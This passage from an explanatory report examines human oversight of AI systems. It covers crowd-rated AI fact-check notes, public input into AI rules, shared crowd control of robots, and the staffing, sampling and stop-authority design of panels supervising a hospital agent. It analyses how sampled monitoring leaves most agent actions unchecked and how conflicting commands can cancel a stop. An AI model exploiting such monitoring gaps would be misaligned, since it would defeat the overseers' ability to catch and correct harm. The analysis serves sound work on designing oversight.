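A smaller share of the AI notes reached the public (13.1%, compared with 18.0% of the human notes), but the AI notes were at a disadvantage. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first, and the AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. It is harder for a note with few ratings to reach a high score.

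Individual ratings were higher for the AI's notes than for human notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.098 among politically neutral raters and 0.095 among left-leaning raters, but only 0.012 among right-leaning raters. A bridging score depends on support from both sides, so the small difference among right-leaning raters limits how much the AI's notes can gain from their popularity with the other two groups.

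Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still had a higher average score (0.21 against 0.18), but the share of notes that would have become public did not differ significantly. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the other cases, a small advantage.

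When people gave reasons for their ratings, they were more likely to credit AI notes than human notes with good sources, and less likely to call AI notes biased. They were also more likely to say that an AI note wasn't needed, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. Among critical ratings, people called 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes incorrect, which was not a significant difference. No expert checked whether these complaints were right, so the study doesn't show which notes were more accurate.

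The SpaceXAI team that runs Community Notes also built an AI system to write notes, called the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026 it was writing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the crowd's ratings.

The Community Writer uses so few ratings partly because software does most of the selection. In four weeks, it received 682,889 posts from X's widest feed. A model dropped 83% of them based on its predictions of which posts would get a helpful note. The system drafted notes for 76,787 posts, but other models rejected most of the drafts, so it submitted notes on only 8,981. The crowd rated a note helpful on 946 of these posts.

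People therefore decide which submitted notes appear, but they never see most of what the software leaves out, so its mistakes can go unnoticed. The widest feed included 73% of the posts that later received a helpful human note, but only 56% remained after the first filter. Anyone using a similar filter in AI oversight should send reviewers a random sample of the rejected outputs.

Another model deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves raters time, but it replaces their verdict with a model's prediction of it. Deleting notes also makes the share rated unhelpful look smaller, so Miller and colleagues count deleted notes as low quality in their comparisons.

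Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% only from people. Miller and colleagues conclude that people saw the AI's notes and felt no need to write another. That may be true in many cases, but some people may not have seen the post. Either way, AI writers have extended the programme's reach. The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% from September 2025 to September 2026.

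In February 2026, X also introduced collaborative notes, which an AI model drafts and then revises using people's ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May 2026.

| Type of note | Share rated helpful | Median number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 9.0% | 23 |
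| AI | 14.1% | 12 |
| Collaborative | 1.8% | 5 |

The AI notes did better than the human notes in De and colleagues' study, the opposite of the raw result in Li and Bakker's test. The most likely explanation is that Li and Bakker's test covered only posts that many users had flagged, where human notes also tend to succeed, while De and colleagues counted human notes on any post.

Feedback improved the collaborative notes, and the last version generally scored higher than the first. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim were among the most useful. But each new version needs new ratings, and only 41% of the people who rated the first version returned to rate the second. Collaborative notes also tend to cover posts that attract no other notes, and those posts may be harder or less visible. Still, a review process that asks people to reread every revision will probably lose many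 reviewers.

The feedback also came from people who were more active and had more polarised viewpoints than other raters. Those who rated collaborative notes had made 936 ratings on average, compared with 252 for raters of other notes. Suggestions from people with extreme viewpoints led to smaller improvements.

### Finding agreement on value questions

Some rules for AI systems, such as whether a chatbot should share political opinions or refuse to help with a cruel joke, depend on values. Several projects have asked the public to help set these rules.

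Polis is an online tool for this kind of consultation. Participants write short statements, such as "The AI should admit when it is unsure", and vote to agree with, disagree with or pass on statements by others. The software arranges people by how similarly they vote and divides them into opinion groups. It then looks for statements that every group supports, using a score called group-informed consensus:

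consensus = the product, over all groups, of (A + 1) / (N + 2)

Here N is the number of people in a group who voted on the statement, and A is the number who agreed. Adding 1 and 2 keeps the score from reaching 0 or 1 after only a few votes. Because the formula multiplies across groups, a group of any size can nearly veto a statement. With groups of 80 and 20, for example, a statement that the whole large group supports and the whole small group rejects scores 0.04, while a statement that 75% of each group supports scores 0.54.

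Polis separates people into distinct groups, whereas Community Notes places them along a continuous scale. Both learn the divisions from votes. Tessler and colleagues note that voting on separate statements works easily with large numbers of people but can miss the reasoning behind their views.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans which rules an AI system should follow. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a model trained on it showed less bias across nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

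This shows that public input can shape a working model without making it less capable. The participants might still disapprove of the model's answers, because people can agree that an AI should be impartial and disagree about whether a particular answer is. Each statement also received only about 34 votes on average.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had more than 1,000 people around the world rank possible responses to sensitive prompts, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not. The company decided which changes to make, so the public's role was advisory.

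Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts group statements from people's written opinions. Participants in the original experiments answered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and finally chose between the system's first statement and its revised one. Each question took about 15 minutes.

More than 5,000 people in the UK took part across these experiments, and they preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. This advantage is modest, but the system produced its statements in seconds rather than the minutes mediators needed. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and Tessler and colleagues report similar results with a demographically representative sample. When they removed parts of the system, they found that choosing among drafts by predicted rankings contributed most to its success.

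A company could use the same procedure to draft rules for a chatbot, but the experiments concerned public policy. They also measured whether people endorsed a statement, and vague statements are easier to endorse. Everyone might agree that "The AI should respect all viewpoints", but a reviewer couldn't use that rule to decide which answers to reject.

### What reliability can mean without a correct answer

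An organisation can't calculate the accuracy of a group's decision about values without a reference standard, but it can check whether repeating the process would give the same result, whether the right people took part and whether minorities accept the outcome.

Stability is the easiest to test, by repeating the process with new people or by splitting the participants at random and comparing the halves. Bridging scores can be less stable than ordinary votes because they depend heavily on the smaller group. In the example with 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning raters, Note B scored 0.45. With new samples of the same size, it would fall below the threshold of 0.40 by chance about one time in six. Even with 50 people from each side, this would happen about one time in eight, so verdicts on notes near the threshold can be unreliable.

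Volunteers who enjoy rating posts can produce a stable result, agreeing with one another every time, and still be unlike the wider public. Random selection and weighting by age, region or politics can help, but someone has to decide which population the raters should represent. Tessler and colleagues describe how US authorities revised the rules for allocating donated kidneys after consulting patients, experts and advocates. A representative sample of Americans would have included few people waiting for a kidney, who had the most at stake. A hospital choosing rules for a medical chatbot might need to recruit extra patients with rare conditions for the same reason.

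Whether minorities accept a result depends partly on how the organisation combines preferences. Suppose four people score two proposed rules out of 10. The first rule gets 9, 9, 9 and 1, and the second gets 6 from everyone. The first has the higher average, 7 against 6, but the second is better for the least satisfied person. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine let researchers choose whether to favour the highest average or the least satisfied person. People can exaggerate how strongly they feel when they give scores, so the later version combines rankings instead.

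A bridging score protects only the minorities that its model can detect. The 2022 version of Community Notes used a single scale for viewpoints because adding a second only reduced the typical prediction error from 0.076 to 0.073. But a small minority has little effect on average error, even if the model predicts its members' ratings badly. A chatbot rule that makes answers useless to blind users could win support from left and right and get a high score if blind users are spread evenly across the political scale.

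An organisation can check for this by reporting approval separately for each group that the rule might harm, including groups the software did not find. It should also ask people in those groups to vote on the final wording, since any statement they supported may have changed during drafting.

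## Crowds that supervise a system while it acts

Most of the people in the earlier examples judged something an AI system had already produced, but AI agents also act. For example, an agent that edits a hospital's patient files might be about to merge the records of two different people. A correct verdict helps little after the merge, so overseers have to notice the mistake in time, decide what to do and have a way to intervene.

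### Several people at one set of controls

Researchers tested shared control of machines long before current AI agents existed. *Real-time Crowd Control of Existing Interfaces* (Lasecki, Murray and colleagues, 2011) presented Legion, a system that let several online workers operate one program or robot together. The workers watched live video of part of a user's screen and sent key presses and mouse clicks, which Legion combined into a single stream of commands.

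In one test, workers drove a small camera robot around obstacles to a tea kettle. In another, they copied a handwritten table into a spreadsheet. The researchers gave each method ten attempts at a task and ended any attempt that lasted more than ten minutes.

| Method | Whose commands go through | Robot runs completed | Average robot time | Spreadsheets completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | One worker's | 4 of 10 | 56 s | Not tested |
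| Mob | Everyone's | 8 of 10 | 206 s | Not tested |
| Vote | The most popular command each second | 8 of 10 | 232 s | 0 of 10 |
| Active | A random worker's, until that worker goes idle | 10 of 10 | 166 s | 9 of 10 |
| Leader | Those of the worker who agrees most with the crowd | 10 of 10 | 102 s | 9 of 10 |

Voting failed on the spreadsheet task, probably because people can fill in a table in many different orders, so the votes rarely followed a single plan. Mixing plans can also be dangerous. If half the workers want to pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, small shifts in the vote can steer the robot into it.

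Having one person in control may have mattered more than how Legion chose that person. The paper reports that the leader method was significantly faster than the active method on the robot task. But the times varied so much that an ordinary t-test on two sets of ten runs gives a t-value of about 1.1, which is far from significant.

The solo result is a poor guide to how an expert would do, because workers who didn't finish quickly tended to disconnect. Three local students, who make a better comparison, took 46 seconds on average to drive the robot alone, less than half as long as the crowd with a leader.

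Legion also gives more influence to workers who agree with the others. Its voting method updates each worker's weight after every round:

new weight = α × old weight + (1 − α) × (total weight of everyone who chose the same action) / N

Here N is the number of voters, and α, a number below 1, controls how slowly the weights change. Suppose nine overseers start with equal weights and α is 0.9. Six keep voting to let an agent continue, and three keep voting to stop it. After 20 one-second rounds, each of the six has about twice the influence of each of the three, even if the three are right. Dawid and Skene's method can also give more weight to a majority that is wrong.

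### Steering a drone around sudden obstacles

Salisbury, Stein and Ramchurn (2015), in *Real-time Opinion Aggregation Methods for Crowd Robotics*, had 480 online workers share control of a simulated drone. Between 4 and 13 people at a time used arrow keys to fly it through rings or down a corridor where walls suddenly appeared. The researchers compared Legion's mob and leader methods with two new ones.

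Real-time majority counts the votes from the last two seconds whenever a new vote arrives, and gives more weight to people who have agreed with the crowd. Real-time Borda converts each key press into points. Someone who presses "forward" gives three points to moving forward, two to not moving and one to moving backward. The same press gives two points to not turning and one each to turning left and turning right. The drone combines the highest-scoring movement with the highest-scoring turn.

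The drone reacted fastest to a new wall under Borda, taking 1.2 seconds, compared with 1.6 under mob. It also flew from ring to ring 1.8 seconds faster under Borda than under leader. It stayed closer to the ideal path under majority (by about 10 cm) and mob (by about 15 cm) than under leader. However, a single malicious worker could ruin the mob method.

Salisbury and colleagues attribute Borda's speed partly to its ability to move and turn the drone at the same time. Under the scoring formula in their paper, however, a movement and a turn can both win only if they tie. The software may have worked differently from the published formula, so anyone reusing the method should check this first.

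The leader method, which had done best in Legion, did poorly here. The drone went without a command for 12.5 seconds of every minute because it depended on one person, who was often slow. Pay may be part of the reason, since Legion's workers earned a bonus for finishing quickly and agreeing with the crowd, while the drone's workers only had to vote.

No expert pilot flew the same course, so the experiment can't show whether a crowd could replace one. Steering also keeps people busy, with about 40 key presses a minute in the pilot tests, whereas someone overseeing a mostly reliable AI agent may wait hours for a mistake.

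### Keeping people on call

A group can respond quickly only if its members are already available. In *Crowds in Two Seconds*, Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues (2011) paid online workers a small amount to stay on call while they did other things, then alerted them with a pop-up and a chime. When the wait could last up to ten minutes, 25% responded within two seconds and 50% within three. A three-cent bonus for a quick response raised these shares to 61% and 74%.

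Longer waits made people less reliable. Without the bonus, the median response took 1.8 seconds when the wait was at most one minute, but 10.3 seconds when it could last 30 minutes. In the second case, only 49% of workers completed the task.

Bernstein and colleagues calculate that an organisation needs eight people on call to get five within three seconds. At the same ratio, a panel of nine would need about 14 people on call. Keeping each person on call cost only 30 cents an hour in 2011, but a hospital could not hire clinicians at that rate. A single expert already on duty does not need to be recruited.

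Workers also need time to respond once they arrive. In the same experiments, they typically took another 3.4 seconds to click on the first verb in a paragraph, a far easier task than judging whether an agent should merge two patient files.

Pushing a group to agree quickly may also lower the quality of its decisions. In another test, workers chose the best still photo from a ten-second video. The fastest method narrowed the search whenever a third of the workers lingered on the same part of the video. It took 11.6 seconds, and its photos scored an average of 5.8 out of 9. A slower method, in which some workers chose photos separately and others then voted, took 41.9 seconds and averaged 6.6. A professional photographer's choices averaged 6.4. The ratings varied too much to be sure of this order, but the crowd's average reached the professional's only with the slower method.

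### What recent studies cover

These experiments are old, and there appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which several people jointly supervise one AI agent. The closest recent work concerns pairs of people operating robots. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), eight pairs completed missions in an average of 293 seconds when they shared an interface in the same room, 352 seconds when they shared it remotely, and 385 seconds when they sat together but had separate interfaces. Remote work was also more mentally demanding. This suggests that overseers should sit together and see the same display, but every condition had two operators, so the study can't show whether a pair performs better than one person.

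Studies of AI agents have mostly looked at people supervising alone. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. Nine such people could easily run the same inadequate test and approve the same faulty code.

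A group might help by dividing the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that a single user must pursue their own goal while also approving the agent's actions, checking its accuracy and anticipating consequences, often faster than they can manage. In the hospital, one overseer could check that the agent has the right patient while another watches for irreversible changes. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works better than having one expert do both.

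### The cost of checking every action

Suppose the hospital's agent takes 600 actions an hour, and nine people check each one for 30 seconds:

600 × 9 × 30 seconds = 162,000 seconds, or 45 person-hours

The hospital would need five panels of nine working without a break whenever the agent runs. Covering those 45 posts day and night would take 189 full-time staff on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays. Having one expert check each action would be much cheaper, but would still need five experts at a time, or 21 full-time staff.

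Even this many people could not stop a harmful action unless the agent waited for their verdict. The agent acts every six seconds, so it would take five more actions during a 30-second check. If it paused for each check, one panel would be enough, but an hour's work would take six hours.

Checking one action in fifty cuts the panel's work by 98%, to 12 actions or 0.9 person-hours an hour, and leaves 588 actions unchecked. If the agent merges the wrong records once, that action has a 98% chance of going unchecked. If it makes the same mistake 50 times in an hour, a random sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one, but many of the other mistakes may already have done harm.

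Assigning nine people to each action is also a poor use of time for random checks. In the same 0.9 person-hours, single reviewers could check 108 actions instead of 12. Suppose single reviewers catch 44% of the faults they see, as the *EduPanel* raters did, while a panel that rejects on three objections catches 84%. The single reviewers would then catch about 8% of all faults and the panel under 2%. The single reviewers would also raise about 11 false alarms an hour, compared with fewer than one from the panel.

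Choosing actions by their possible consequences should work better than either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a system that separates actions that change something from less consequential steps. If only 12 of the 600 actions change a patient's file, the panel could check all 12 in the same 0.9 person-hours. The hospital could also refer actions the agent is uncertain about, as in the pneumonia study.

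But the selection rule can be wrong. An online search that seems harmless could send a patient's details outside the hospital, so a few random checks of supposedly minor actions are still worthwhile.

### Who may stop the system

When overseers give an agent conflicting commands, one must take precedence. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) studies agents that serve several users with different levels of authority. Under its rules, the agent may not satisfy a user's request at the expense of a conflicting one from someone more senior. This rule is reasonable for scheduling work, but it is dangerous when someone needs to stop the agent, because a senior clinician's "continue", for example, would cancel a junior colleague's "stop".

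*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews other proposals, which would use voting theory to settle conflicts or let participants veto an AI's suggestions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) argues that deciding whose interests come first is partly a choice about governance, so better software alone can't settle it.

Letting any overseer stop the agent ensures that a lone correct objection takes effect, but it may cause many needless stops. Suppose each of nine overseers independently presses "stop" on 1% of sound actions. The agent would be stopped on 8.6% of sound actions, or about 52 times an hour if they check all 600 actions it takes in that time. Requiring two objections reduces this to about twice an hour, but the agent would then continue when only one overseer notices a real fault.

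If the panel checks only 12 important actions an hour, letting any member stop the agent causes about one needless stop an hour, which a hospital could probably tolerate. The hospital could let any overseer pause the agent but only one named person restart it. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes a similar division for payments, where one party may only request a payment and another may only approve it.

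The hospital must also decide what happens when too few people respond. Holding the action is usually safer, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a patient's records could leave some of them missing. The overseers may therefore need a way to reverse its work as well as stop it.

One expert on duty avoids most of these problems and can act at once. But if the expert misses a fault, nobody else is there to intervene.

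### Who is responsible for a missed fault

Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, define someone as responsible for a harm only if, at some point, they could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. In their example, there are three factories and three lakes, and each factory dumps waste into one of two nearby lakes. If two factories choose the same lake, its fish die. When all three choose at once, no factory can guarantee that the fish survive, so none is responsible under this definition.

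A secret majority vote among nine overseers leaves the same gap in responsibility. If all nine approve a harmful action, each can truthfully say that their objection would have changed nothing. If each had a button that could stop the action without the others' agreement, all nine would be responsible.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if control can be divided so that at least k parties are responsible for every harm, then this can be done with only k parties. A hospital that wants two people to be answerable for every harmful action therefore needs only two overseers, each able to stop the agent alone.

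The definition covers only whether a person could have acted, not whether they had the time or knowledge to see that they should. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that people can trace a system's behaviour to someone who understood it and could influence it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no real power to prevent. A single expert in charge of 600 actions an hour would be in that position, even if their job description clearly assigned them the role.

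### Fatigue and confidentiality

Watching a system for hours is tiring. Salisbury (2018), in *Crowd Robotics*, argues that crowds have an advantage over a single pilot because fresh workers can replace tired ones. An organisation can also rotate experts, and needs fewer experts than crowd workers to cover each shift. In either case, someone who takes over partway through a task may not know what the agent did earlier.

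Replacing overseers won't help if the job itself is unmanageable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They wanted clearer responsibilities and contact with other overseers, which are easier to provide in a group than for an expert working alone.

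Working in a group can also frustrate people. Some of Legion's workers emailed the researchers to complain that the robot ignored their instructions, when other workers had outvoted them. People who think their input has no effect may stop paying attention, so the display should show when the group has overruled someone. Legion's designers had tried showing workers the crowd's chosen action, but the workers began to copy it.

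A single expert protects confidentiality better, because each extra reviewer is another person who sees the patient's file. Legion let users choose which part of their screen the crowd could see. A hospital could similarly hide names and unrelated records, but this might also hide what reviewers need to spot a mistake. For example, a reviewer who can't see two patients' dates of birth may be unable to tell that the agent is merging the wrong files.
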